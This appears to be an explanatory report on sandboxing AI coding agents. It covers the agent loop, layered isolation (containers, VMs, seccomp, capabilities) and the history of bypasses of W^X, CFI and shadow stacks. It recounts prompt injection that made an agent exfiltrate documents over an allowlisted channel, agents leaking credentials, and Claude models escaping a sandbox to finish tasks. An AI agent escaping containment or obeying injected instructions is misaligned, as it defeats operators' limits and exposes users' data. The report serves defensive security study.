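# Can layered sandboxes contain AI agents that find new ways past security mitigations?

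## What is a sandboxed AI agent, and what counts as breaking out?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps, usually by running commands and code. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a software project's files, runs the tests and tries something else if the tests fail. Because its commands run on a real computer, developers often confine them to a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The agent escapes if it gains any access that the sandbox's designers meant to deny.

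Most sandboxes combine several protections, so that the failure of one does not give an attacker full access. Security engineers call this defence in depth. They developed many of these protections before AI agents existed, to stop human intruders. Agents are unusual because the model that writes the code inside the sandbox may also be able to find flaws in the sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, reports that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

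### From model output to running command

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles such a task. A program on the programmer's computer assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the programmer's request. It sends the prompt to a server, normally in a data centre, where the model runs. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If it returns a tool call, the program on the programmer's computer carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

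That cycle is the agent loop, and the program that runs it is the harness. In one step traced in course slides from UT Austin, the model, Claude Fable 5, chooses to run a test suite. The harness, Claude Code, checks the request against its policy and has the operating system run the tests with ordinary permissions. The line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" then becomes part of the model's next input. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states, "The model never runs anything." A sandbox of this kind therefore confines the commands, not the model. When an agent escapes, its commands have gained access to the computer or network outside the sandbox, while the model is still on its server.

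The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. In Codex CLI it runs outside, and the sandbox covers only the built-in tool for shell commands. Third-party tools connected through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, must enforce their own limits. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the controller runs on the host (the computer that the sandbox is supposed to protect) and passes commands to a small server inside the sandbox, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

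Anthropic first ran its hosted agent service with everything in one container. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that code written by the model ran alongside the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where the sandboxed code could not reach them.

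Moving the harness out of the sandbox can still leave it open to attack, because it has to read what comes back. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, keeps its testing framework outside the sandbox and sends commands in. UK AISI acknowledges in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that a sandboxed agent might one day attack the framework through that connection. The harness is then part of the attack surface, which is all the code and interfaces that the confined program can reach.

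### Code execution by design

An ordinary intruder must first find a way to run code on a target, usually by exploiting a flaw in a public-facing program or tricking someone into opening a file. An agent can already run code. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, note that code execution inside the container is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation". In their tests, the model has an interactive command line, the standard utilities and a network connection, and for most tasks it has full administrator rights inside the container. Without a sandbox, an agent has even more access. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, points out that a rogue agent with a shell can do anything its user could do by running a command.

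Many protections are meant to stop an attacker from hijacking a trusted program to run the attacker's own code. An agent can already run code in its sandbox, so these protections matter only when it attacks something on the boundary, such as the underlying operating system.

### The boundaries in order

The innermost boundary surrounds the process, which is a single running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory and a set of permissions, and a sandbox can narrow those permissions further. Codex CLI does this with Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux and with Seatbelt on macOS, all of which can restrict access to files and the network. Claude Code has a similar sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that by default the agent may read files, may write only inside the project folder, and has no network access.

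The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, files and devices. A process requests access to them through system calls. The kernel also enforces the restrictions on each process, so a flaw in the kernel can undo all of them. This is one reason to limit which system calls a process can make, using a facility such as Linux's seccomp.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, features called namespaces give the group its own file system, network and user identities, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains. Docker is the best-known container system, and *Inside the Scaffold* lists five coding agents that rely on it as their main protection. But all the containers on a host share its kernel, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) treats a kernel bug in one as a bug in all of them. One alternative, gVisor, runs a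 second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel.

A virtual machine goes further and gives the confined code its own kernel, running on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over the inner kernel still has to get through the hypervisor or one of its simulated devices. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines with few devices to attack. Marchand and colleagues report that the largest cloud providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on plain Docker.

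Finally, a sandbox can limit the agent's outbound network traffic, which is called egress control. A common method is to route requests through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy forwards requests to domain names on an allowlist and blocks the rest.

The layers of a sandbox are nested for some routes out but not for others. A process inside a container inside a virtual machine has to break through each layer to reach the host's files. It may be able to send data to a stranger without breaking through any of them, because the network connection already passes through them all. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* says that a sandbox works only "if all relevant effects are mediated", so each route out needs its own check.

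### Vulnerabilities, exploits and mitigations

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security rule, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An exploit is a working way to gain forbidden access using one or more vulnerabilities. The most important vulnerabilities in kernels and hypervisors often involve memory corruption, because much of this software is written in C, which does not check whether a program stays within the memory it has set aside.

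*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple case. A program keeps a variable named isAdmin, which is false for an ordinary user. If the variable sits in memory next to a space reserved for text, and the program copies in whatever the user types without checking the length, a long enough input spills over into isAdmin and changes its value. The program then treats the user as an administrator. The vulnerability is the missing length check, and the exploit is the overlong input that takes advantage of it.

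An attacker can divert a program by using the same kind of spill to change a return address, the stored location where the program should continue once its current function ends. In the classic version, the attacker's input also contained machine instructions, and the altered address pointed to them. This worked because, as Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains, computers keep code and data in the same memory, with no hardware tag to distinguish user input from instructions.

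Exploit mitigations leave the vulnerability in place and make it harder to use. Three of them are now standard.

- **Non-executable memory (W^X, "write xor execute").** Any page of memory can be writable or executable, but not both. Input that arrives as data cannot then run as code. The rule does not stop an attacker from misusing code that is already in the program, and it needs exceptions for software that generates code as it runs, such as the JavaScript engine in a browser.
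- **Stack canaries.** The program places a secret value between a function's variables and its return address, and checks the value just before the function returns. A spill that runs on into the return address also alters the canary, and the program stops. An attacker who learns the secret can write it back unchanged.
- **Address space layout randomisation (ASLR).** The system puts a program's code and data at unpredictable locations, so the attacker does not know where to point an altered address. KASLR does the same for the kernel each time the machine starts. A second flaw that leaks an address can give the layout away.

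*Kernel Self-Protection*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, separates deterministic protections from statistical ones. Read-only memory is deterministic because nobody can write to it while the restriction is in force. Canaries and KASLR are statistical because they fail once an attacker has gathered enough information about the running system, so they are much weaker against an attacker who can keep probing.

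A mitigation bypass is an exploit that succeeds even though a given mitigation is switched on. The isAdmin case is a simple example. The exploit injects no code, so W^X does not apply. It alters no return address, so it need not touch the canary, and because the two items are adjacent, the attacker does not need to know where either one is. Control-flow integrity and shadow stacks, two later mitigations that check a program's jumps and returns, would not detect it either. Every mitigation here works as intended, but the attack falls outside its designers' assumptions. In *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call a defence's tendency to fail when its assumptions hold only in part "fragility".

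### Ways out

The most technical way out of a sandbox is to exploit a flaw in the boundary itself, such as a memory corruption bug. Other kinds of flaws work too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites "Leaky Vessels", a 2024 flaw in runc, the component that starts containers in many systems. Runc left a reference to a host directory open, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's files. Network boundaries can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in Vercel's sandbox in October. The remedy for such flaws is a patch, which has to be written and then installed.

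In a misconfiguration, the software works as written, but someone has set it up to allow too much. A container may run in "privileged" mode, which switches off much of its isolation, or it may have access to Docker's control channel. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and fast-moving prototypes. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists failures that the company's security testers found repeatedly over six months of assessing agents, including missing controls on outbound network traffic and passwords or keys stored as plain text. Specialists make these mistakes too. While Marchand and colleagues were building their escape tests, models found four ways out that the team had not intended, two of them through default login credentials.

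An agent can also leave a sandbox by using a permitted channel for a purpose nobody intended. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist permitted that traffic. Instructions hidden in a file got the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by the company Pillar Security in which an agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. A stronger container or virtual machine would not have prevented either case.

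Whether this last route counts as an escape depends partly on the definition. Marchand and colleagues count a success only when the model reads a particular file on the host, which makes scoring unambiguous but excludes misuse of permitted channels. A low escape rate on a container test is therefore little guide to whether data could leave over an approved connection. The broader definition, access that the designers meant to deny, covers both examples and is more useful to someone whose documents have been taken.

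### Why an agent would try

Sometimes an agent tries to break out of its sandbox because a person told it to. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) tested a model's abilities by instructing it to break out of a virtual machine. A careless or malicious user could give a similar order.

In other cases the instruction comes from text the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a project file or a tool's output. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats an outsider's words as part of its task. An order and an injection can be hard to tell apart. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked routine, and the agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

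An agent may also bypass a restriction simply because it blocks the agent's task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. The company expects better models to make fewer mistakes but also to be better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. Milder overreach is easier to measure, and Rashidi cites rates of up to 17.1% for harmless actions beyond what the user had asked for.

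Training and filters make all of this rarer but don't rule it out. On one test of prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5 or 6% of the time when they could adapt over a hundred tries. A sandbox is meant to contain the agent's actions whatever causes them. Rashidi separates the two problems: a well-behaved model can still run a dangerous command if nothing stops it, and a hijacked model's action has no effect if the system refuses it.

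The question is therefore whether layered sandboxes hold against an agent that does try to get out. Marchand and colleagues test this by telling the model that escape is the goal and running no monitoring that might catch it. They also plant a known weakness in each sandbox, so their success rates do not estimate how often agents escape from well-defended systems in ordinary use. The answer also depends on how long the agent may keep trying. In their tests, success rates rose with the amount of text a model could process in an attempt, and they warn that repeated failures at one limit do not show that a sandbox has no hole.

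## What do control-flow integrity, shadow stacks, seccomp and capability removal each prevent?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) and shadow stacks limit where a program can jump after an attacker has corrupted its memory. Seccomp and capability removal limit which operations a process can request from the rest of the system, whether or not its memory has been corrupted. In an AI agent's sandbox, seccomp and capability removal restrict the agent's own commands, while CFI and shadow stacks, like other exploit mitigations, matter mostly in the programs around the agent, such as the kernel, a hypervisor or a network proxy.

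### Control-flow integrity

Most jumps in a program have a destination fixed in the code. An attacker who corrupts the program's data cannot change these jumps, because the code is in read-only memory. Other jumps, called indirect transfers, read their destination from data while the program runs. A sorting function, for instance, may call a comparison function whose address it was given. A function that has finished also reads its return address from the stack, the memory that records unfinished function calls. An attacker who overwrites either kind of address can send the program somewhere else. W^X prevents injected code from running, so the attacker usually chooses a useful piece of code that the program already contains.

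Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, proposed checking every indirect transfer against a control-flow graph, a map of the program prepared in advance. Each node of the graph is a location in the code, and an edge from *s* to *t* means that the program may legitimately pass from *s* to *t*. For an indirect transfer at *s*, the permitted set is

*T*(*s*) = { *t* : the graph contains an edge from *s* to *t* }

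and the rule is that the actual destination must belong to *T*(*s*). If it does not, the program stops.

Their tool adds the checks to a finished program. It puts a numeric label at each valid destination and inserts a few instructions before each indirect transfer to check for the right label. In their example, the function sort2 calls a sorting function twice, once with the comparison "less than" and once with "greater than". Both comparison functions carry the label 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before calling either. If an attacker has changed the function pointer to an address without that label, the check fails.

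Abadi and colleagues wanted the rule to hold even if an attacker could rewrite all of the program's data at any moment, and they proved that it does for a simplified machine. They modeled a run of the program as a sequence of states *S*₀ → *S*₁ → … → *S*ₙ, where each arrow is either an ordinary instruction or a move by the attacker. The attacker can change data but not the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The theorem is that after every ordinary instruction, the program counter is at a location that the graph allows. An attacker can therefore choose among the permitted paths but cannot make the program leave the graph.

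The proof assumes that the labels occur nowhere else in the code, that the program cannot modify its code, and that it cannot run data as code. CFI relies on W^X, an older mitigation, for the last two conditions. It also assumes that the program will not make system calls that switch W^X off, and that the attacker cannot alter a few processor registers. "In general, assumptions are often vulnerabilities," the paper notes. Programs that generate code while they run are harder to protect, because a compiler cannot add checks to code that does not exist yet.

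CFI permits every path in the control-flow graph, including harmful ones. Abadi and colleagues went through a set of well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have prevented nearly all of them. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and some similar attacks, which made a program parse text incorrectly and launch a command shell. The target could legitimately launch other programs, so there was no illegal jump to detect.

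### Coarse and fine-grained CFI

The control-flow graph is never exact. A compiler usually cannot work out which function a pointer will point to, so it has to allow every plausible target. Labels can lose further precision. If one call may go only to function A and another may go to A or B, a simple scheme gives A and B the same label, which lets the first call reach B as well.

Coarse-grained CFI puts many destinations into one permitted set, such as the start of every function. Fine-grained CFI uses more information, often the types of a function's arguments and result, to make the sets smaller. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016), in a survey also titled *Control-Flow Integrity*, complain that researchers use both terms inconsistently. They prefer to count the permitted destinations.

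Suppose a program has 50,000 bytes of code and 100 functions. It stores the addresses of 40 of these functions in memory so that it can call them indirectly. Of the 40, 12 take two arguments, and 5 of those take two whole numbers and return true or false. "Less than" and "greater than" are among the 5, and they are the only functions that the program's sorting function should call.

| Rule for the sorting function's call | Permitted destinations | Destinations it never needs |
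|---|---|---|
| No CFI | 50,000 | 49,998 |
| Start of any function | 100 | 98 |
| Any function whose address the program stores | 40 | 38 |
| The same, with two arguments | 12 | 10 |
| The same, with matching types | 5 | 3 |
| Only the two comparison functions | 2 | 0 |

The first row is so large because x86 instructions vary in length, and a jump can land in the middle of one. Every version of CFI in the table prevents that, so even the coarsest rule is useful. Abadi and colleagues built working attacks on a short median-finding function. Each attack began with a jump into the middle of an existing function, and a coarse control-flow graph was enough to block them.

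The remaining destinations are harder to assess. The rule that permits 40 removes 99.92% of the original destinations, and the rule that permits 5 removes 99.99%. Researchers used to report such percentages as a measure of security. Burow and colleagues object that nearly every design scores above 99%, and that the remainder is often enough for an attacker. Security also depends on what the remaining functions do. If one of the three unneeded functions in the type-matching row deletes a user's record, a corrupted pointer can still call it. Even with two permitted destinations, an attacker could swap one comparison for the other and reverse the list's order.

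Burow and colleagues call the permitted sets equivalence classes. They suggest dividing the number of classes by the size of the largest one, so that a higher score means more security. In the example, a single class of 40 functions scores 1/40, or 0.025. If sorting the functions by their number of arguments gives four classes, of 5, 15, 12 and 8 functions, the score is 4/15, or about 0.27. If sorting them by type gives 16 classes and the largest contains 8 functions, the score is 16/8, or 2.

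The size of the largest class matters because class sizes can vary widely within a program. Burow and colleagues measured the classes that several CFI tools produced on a standard set of test programs. One tool offered four levels of precision, from a single class for everything to full type matching. On a version of the Perl interpreter, the more precise levels gave mostly smaller classes, but a few were still about as large as the typical class at the coarsest level. On a chess program, all four levels produced just one class. Precision elsewhere in a program does little to stop an attacker who can corrupt a pointer at a call with an unusually large class.

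Widely used versions of CFI differ a good deal in precision. Gaidis, Milburn and colleagues (2023), in *FineIBT*, describe three:

- **Intel's Indirect Branch Tracking.** The processor requires every indirect call or jump to land on a special marker instruction. All markers count equally, so the whole program has one permitted set.
- **Microsoft's Control Flow Guard.** It keeps a map of valid function starts and checks each indirect call against it. It is about as coarse as Intel's scheme and does not check returns.
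- **The CFI in Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler.** It compares types, like the rule that permits 5 destinations in the example.

*FineIBT* adds finer checks on top of Intel's markers, and in the paper's tests it slowed programs by less than 2%. The original software version of CFI slowed them by 16% on average and by 45% in the worst case. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to use coarse CFI than it used to be, though compatibility with old code can still be a problem.

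*A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig et al., 2025) reports tests of LLVM's control-flow integrity (CFI) on four real flaws with public attack code. CFI stopped the attacks on sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands as administrator, and on the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG. In both attacks, an overflow changed a function pointer, and CFI rejected the pointer when the program tried to use it. CFI did not stop the other two attacks. One, on the media library Bento4, crashes the program without redirecting it. The other uses a flaw in the XML library libxmljs, at a point where C and C++ code meet and the compiler lacks the information needed to add a check.

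Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Houy and colleagues note that a different attack might exploit the two flaws that CFI protected against. Their selection also left out two things that matter more to an agent's sandbox than a speech synthesiser does: the Linux kernel, which has its own version of LLVM's CFI, and code that a program generates while running.

### Shadow stacks

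CFI is particularly weak at checking returns. In the sort2 example, the sorting function can return to two places, one after each call. The graph permits both because it does not record which call is in progress. A function called from 300 places could return to any of the 300. An attacker who can overwrite return addresses can exploit this. In return-oriented programming, the attacker writes a series of false return addresses so that the program runs fragments of its own code in an order its programmers never intended.

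A shadow stack reduces the permitted targets of a return to one. When a function call stores a return address on the ordinary stack, a copy goes onto a second, protected stack. When the function ends, the processor or added code takes the top address from each stack, and the program continues only if they match. Each return must therefore go back to the call it belongs to.

The copy is useful only if the attacker cannot change it too. *Shining Light On Shadow Stacks*, a 2018 survey of designs, points out that this is harder than protecting CFI's tables, because a shadow stack changes at every call and return, while the tables never change and can stay in read-only memory. Abadi and colleagues kept their shadow stack in a separate memory segment and used CFI to keep other code from reaching it. The average slowdown, including CFI, was 21%.

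Newer processors implement shadow stacks in hardware. Intel's version is part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), which also includes the Indirect Branch Tracking described above. A call instruction pushes the return address onto both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, and a return instruction compares the two copies. If they differ, the processor raises a fault. Special settings on the shadow stack's memory pages block ordinary write instructions, even those the kernel executes, according to Gaidis and colleagues. AMD has a similar feature.

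Arm's equivalent is the Guarded Control Stack. *Guarded Control Stack support for AArch64 Linux*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as a per-thread setting available only on 64-bit Arm. The hardware also has a mode that keeps the second stack without comparing return addresses, but Linux does not support it.

A program needs more than a suitable processor to have a shadow stack. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, Intel and AMD machines also need a kernel built with the option and libraries compiled for it. The code that loads a program then has to ask the kernel to turn the feature on. When a process starts a new program, the kernel turns the feature off until the loader asks again.

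According to the same page, 64-bit Linux supports shadow stacks only for ordinary programs, and Indirect Branch Tracking, Intel's coarse check on calls and jumps, only for the kernel. The kernel is a container's main boundary, and an agent attacking it would face Indirect Branch Tracking, perhaps with a finer software check added, but no hardware shadow stack. A proxy or another helper program outside the container could have a hardware shadow stack.

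A shadow stack also protects only return addresses. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) points out that the x86 version does not cover the frame pointer, a neighbouring value that the program uses to find a function's variables. A stack canary can detect damage to both the return address and the frame pointer, so shadow stacks do not entirely replace canaries. Neither would detect the change to the isAdmin variable in the earlier example.

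### Seccomp

Linux offers every process many system calls, and most programs use only some of them. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call.

The filter is a small program that works as a function:

*f*(call number, architecture, instruction address, *a*₁, …, *a*₆) → allow or deny

The *a* values are the call's arguments (at most six). If the result is "deny", the kernel can return an error, kill the thread, kill the whole process or pass the decision to a supervisor program. A filter for a program that only converts text might allow reading, writing, memory requests and exiting, and deny everything else, including new network connections.

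Child processes inherit their parent's seccomp filters. A process can add more filters if its existing ones allow that, but a new filter cannot loosen an old one, because the kernel applies the strictest result. If two filters allow the sets of system calls *A* and *B*, the process can make only the calls in *A* ∩ *B*.

A seccomp filter can examine only the values passed directly in a system call. Many of these values are pointers, which are the memory addresses where the actual data is stored. When a process asks to open notes.txt, the filter receives the address of the text "notes.txt" but cannot read the text. It can therefore block a process from opening any files, but it cannot restrict the process to one folder. Other layers, such as Landlock or a container's file system, can do that.

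Seccomp filters are deliberately prevented from following pointers in system call arguments. If a filter could follow a pointer, it might approve a harmless file name, and another thread might then change the name before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters avoid this race by checking only the arguments themselves. The race can return if a filter passes a decision to a supervisor that reads the process's memory, so the documentation recommends that the supervisor copy the data before deciding.

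A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "no network traffic after reading a password". Nor can it distinguish a test report from someone's private key in the bytes a process writes. The documentation states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

The biggest mistake the seccomp documentation warns about is failing to check the architecture value. Some processors accept system calls under more than one convention, and the numbering differs between them. On 64-bit x86 Linux, call number 2 opens a file under the normal convention but creates a new process under the older 32-bit one. A filter that checks only the number may therefore approve one operation when the process is requesting another. Checking the architecture value is not quite enough on x86, because a third convention, x32, reports the same value as the normal one, so a filter can tell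 them apart only by how the calls are numbered.

For similar reasons, the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* recommends listing allowed calls rather than forbidden ones. Developers have to update a list of forbidden calls whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option. The kernel also sometimes ignores part of an argument that the filter checks in full, so a process may be able to pass a forbidden value in a form the filter does not recognise.

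A seccomp allowlist works best when its author knows which system calls the program needs. These are much harder to predict for a coding agent than for a video decoder, because the agent may run compilers, package managers, databases and programs it has just written. A list that supports all of these has to be long, and the agent can make any call on it and exploit any flaw in the kernel code that carries out those calls.

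### Removing privileges and functions

Traditionally, Unix processes run by the administrator, known as root, bypassed the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes were subject to them. Linux has since split root's power into separate capabilities. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41, including one that allows a process to set the system clock, another to configure the network, and another to load new code into the kernel. Before a privileged operation, the kernel checks that the thread making the request has the required capability, so a process can be root inside a container and still be unable to change the host's clock.

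How well capability removal protects a system depends on how finely root's privileges are divided, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone covers mounting file systems, administering many devices and a long list of other operations. According to the manual page, it can "plausibly be called 'the new root'". In some circumstances, it also lets a process suspend another process's seccomp filter. A container that keeps CAP_SYS_ADMIN because one program needs to mount a disk may therefore have a weaker seccomp layer as well.

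A thread that permanently gives up a capability can normally regain it only by running a program file that carries extra privileges, such as sudo. The no_new_privs setting prevents this by stopping the kernel from adding privileges when a process starts a program. A process cannot unset the setting, and child processes inherit it. It does not remove privileges the process already has.

An ordinary process must set no_new_privs before it can install a seccomp filter. Otherwise it could install a malicious filter and then run a privileged program under it. If that program tried to give up its root privileges, the filter could block the call but report success, and the program would unknowingly keep running as root. The seccomp manual page gives this as the reason for the requirement.

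Namespaces control which resources a process can name. A process in its own file-system namespace has no path to most of the host's files, and one in its own process namespace cannot refer to the host's other processes. Anything the operator places inside the namespace remains available to the process, including a shared folder or a control socket mounted by mistake.

Namespaces can also enlarge the attack surface. According to the capabilities manual page, creating most kinds of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but since Linux 3.8 any process can create a user namespace, which has its own set of user identities. Inside it, the process can hold capabilities that it lacks outside. These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the namespace, but they still let the process reach kernel code that only root could reach before. Some container systems therefore stop programs inside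 the container from creating user namespaces.

A developer can also remove functions at a higher level, in a scripting language. Lua, which many games and other applications embed, keeps its file functions in one library and its operating-system functions in another, and an application can start the interpreter without them. Scripts can still reach files, though, because Lua's basic library includes dofile and loadfile, which open files by name, and its package library can load files too. Once the developer removes those as well, a script can still do arithmetic, handle text and call functions the application provides, but the language gives it no command for opening a file. This protection depends on the interpreter having no exploitable flaw and on the application not offering file access under another name. The interpreter is still an ordinary process, so if a script corrupts its memory,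 removing the commands no longer restricts the script, and its access depends on which system calls the process can make.

Seccomp's original strict mode permits only four system calls: read, write, exit and one for returning from a signal. The seccomp manual page recommends it for number-crunching programs that have to run untrusted code. A program in strict mode can still read and write any file or connection that was open when the mode began.

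The same approach works for an agent's tools. An agent that can only read files in one folder and propose edits can do far less than one with a shell. But useful tools tend to restore the functions that were removed. An agent that can edit a project's tests and run them can run any code, because tests are code. The tests therefore still need a sandbox, even if the agent has no shell.

### Using a flaw and reaching a flaw

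CFI and shadow stacks act after an attacker has reached a flaw and corrupted memory. Seccomp, dropped capabilities, namespaces and missing functions act earlier, by keeping the attacker away from the code that contains the flaw. Suppose a kernel has 350 system calls, 10 of which contain an undiscovered exploitable flaw, and a filter allows 60 calls. If the flaws were spread evenly, the process could reach fewer than two of them on average. The filter would make the others unreachable through system calls, but it would not make the reachable ones harder to exploit. CFI in the kernel would leave all 10 in place and make some of them harder to exploit. Real flaws are not spread evenly, since some calls have far more code behind them than others.

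Neither approach affects what the permitted code is supposed to do. In the Claude Cowork upload described earlier, the agent read files it was allowed to read and sent them to a server it was allowed to contact. Every indirect call could have gone to a permitted function and every return to its proper caller. The agent needed the system calls for reading files and sending data to do its ordinary work, and neither operation required root privileges. To stop the upload with these measures, an operator would have had to remove the files or the connection, which the agent needed to do its job.

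| Protection | Type | What it rules out | Who or what enforces it | What it leaves available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Constrains the use of a flaw | Indirect calls and jumps outside the permitted set; in some versions, returns too | Checks that a compiler or rewriting tool adds, or the processor | Every path in the graph; changes to data alone |
| Shadow stack | Constrains the use of a flaw | Returns to any address except the one that the call recorded | The processor, or added code | Calls and jumps; changes to data alone |
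| Seccomp | Shrinks the attack surface | System calls that the filter denies | The kernel, at each system call | Everything that the allowed calls can do, including flaws behind them |
| Dropped Linux capabilities, with no_new_privs | Shrinks the attack surface | Privileged operations, and regaining privileges by starting a program | The kernel, at each privileged operation and each program start | Everything that an ordinary user can do |
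| Namespaces | Shrinks the attack surface | Access to files, processes and networks that have no name inside | The kernel, when a process refers to something | Whatever the operator places inside; the shared kernel |
| Functions removed from an interpreter or tool | Shrinks the attack surface | Requests that the language or tool no longer offers | The interpreter or the harness | The remaining functions; flaws in the interpreter |

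## How were earlier exploit mitigations bypassed?

Researchers have mostly bypassed exploit mitigations by using what the mitigations still allow. Under non-executable memory (W^X), an attacker can reuse the program's own code. Under control-flow integrity (CFI), an attacker can still follow the permitted paths, and neither mitigation stops an attacker from tampering with the program's data. Researchers repeatedly showed that these remaining options could do more harm than defenders had assumed. They mostly attacked web servers, file servers and browsers, rather than the kernels and proxies around an AI agent.

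### Non-executable memory

By 2007, Windows, OpenBSD and a patch for Linux could all enforce W^X, which stops attackers from running code they have injected, and AMD and Intel had added support for it to their processors. Attackers could still make a program run functions it had already loaded, usually from the standard C library. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) gives two reasons why defenders thought this much less dangerous: an attacker could call one function after another but could not build loops or branches, and the library's maintainers could remove the most useful functions.

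Shacham's attack showed that both beliefs were wrong. It calls no functions and instead uses fragments of two or three instructions. The C library contains thousands of these fragments, including many that the compiler did not intend to create. The unintended ones exist because a processor that starts reading in the middle of an x86 instruction often finds another valid one. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where a reader could find "dress" inside "address". With enough fragments, an attacker can carry out any computation, including loops and decisions, and removing functions from the library does not prevent this.

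The first evidence for this technique, return-oriented programming, was narrow. Shacham examined one version of one C library on one Linux distribution, and assumed the attacker already controlled the stack. He conjectured that other large bodies of x86 code would also contain enough fragments for the attack. The conjecture held up well. Within a year, researchers had extended the technique to SPARC, a very different processor design, and *The Beast is in Your Memory* (Davi, Lehmann and Sadeghi, 2014) described it as part of nearly every exploit.

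### Coarse control-flow integrity

Return-oriented programming depends on jumps that the original program would never make, and CFI checks for those jumps. But Abadi and colleagues' original version was slow and needed a precise map of the program, which is hard to make without source code. Later tools worked on already compiled commercial software and ran faster, because they sorted the permitted destinations into only two or three sets. They still ruled out more than 98% of the places an attacker could otherwise jump to. It was not yet clear whether the remaining destinations contained enough useful code for an attack.

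In *Out Of Control* (2014), Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues showed that attackers could bypass coarse control-flow integrity. They compared three such schemes and wrote a working exploit that obeyed the rules of the strictest, CCFIR. The exploit, adapted from a winning entry in the 2012 Pwn2Own hacking contest, targeted Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7 with W^X and address randomisation (ASLR) switched on. It needed only one flaw, which both revealed where things were in memory and gave the attacker control of a jump. Such leaks were already common in exploits, so ASLR's assumption that the attacker does not know the memory layout was already weak.

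Göktaş and colleagues built only one exploit, for one browser, which is a small sample. For Internet Explorer 9, Firefox 24, Acrobat Reader and Microsoft Office, they only counted the usable fragments, and found many. But other researchers reached the same conclusion. Between February and August 2014, at least five studies, two of them by Göktaş and colleagues, reported bypasses of coarse CFI or related detectors.

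According to *Losing Control* (Conti, Crane and colleagues, 2015), researchers concentrated on fine-grained CFI because coarse CFI had failed. Göktaş and colleagues also wanted a check that each function returns to its actual caller, which a shadow stack provides.

### Precise control-flow integrity

Fine-grained CFI rests on the hope that an accurate enough map leaves no harmful paths. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested this by imagining the most accurate map possible. For an indirect jump or call at location *s*, they permitted only

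*T*\*(*s*) = { *t* : the program goes from *s* to *t* in some harmless run }

Removing any further destination would break the program. Nobody knows how to build this version, but it is a useful limit because an attack that stays within *T*\* also stays within the larger sets of any real scheme that uses a fixed map.

Their attacker could write any values to any writable memory, but only at one point in the program's run. W^X was on, and the team assumed nobody could tamper with the shadow stack. They tested six programs and confirmed by hand that every indirect jump in their attacks also occurred in normal use. For four of the programs, they also checked whether a real, published flaw would give an attacker that control over memory, but they could not reproduce the public exploits for the other two.

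The last two columns of this table show the results for an attacker who controls memory and has the most serious goal, which is to use all of the program's permissions.

| Program | Did the real flaw give control of memory under CFI? | Goal reached with CFI alone | Goal reached with CFI and a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
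| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
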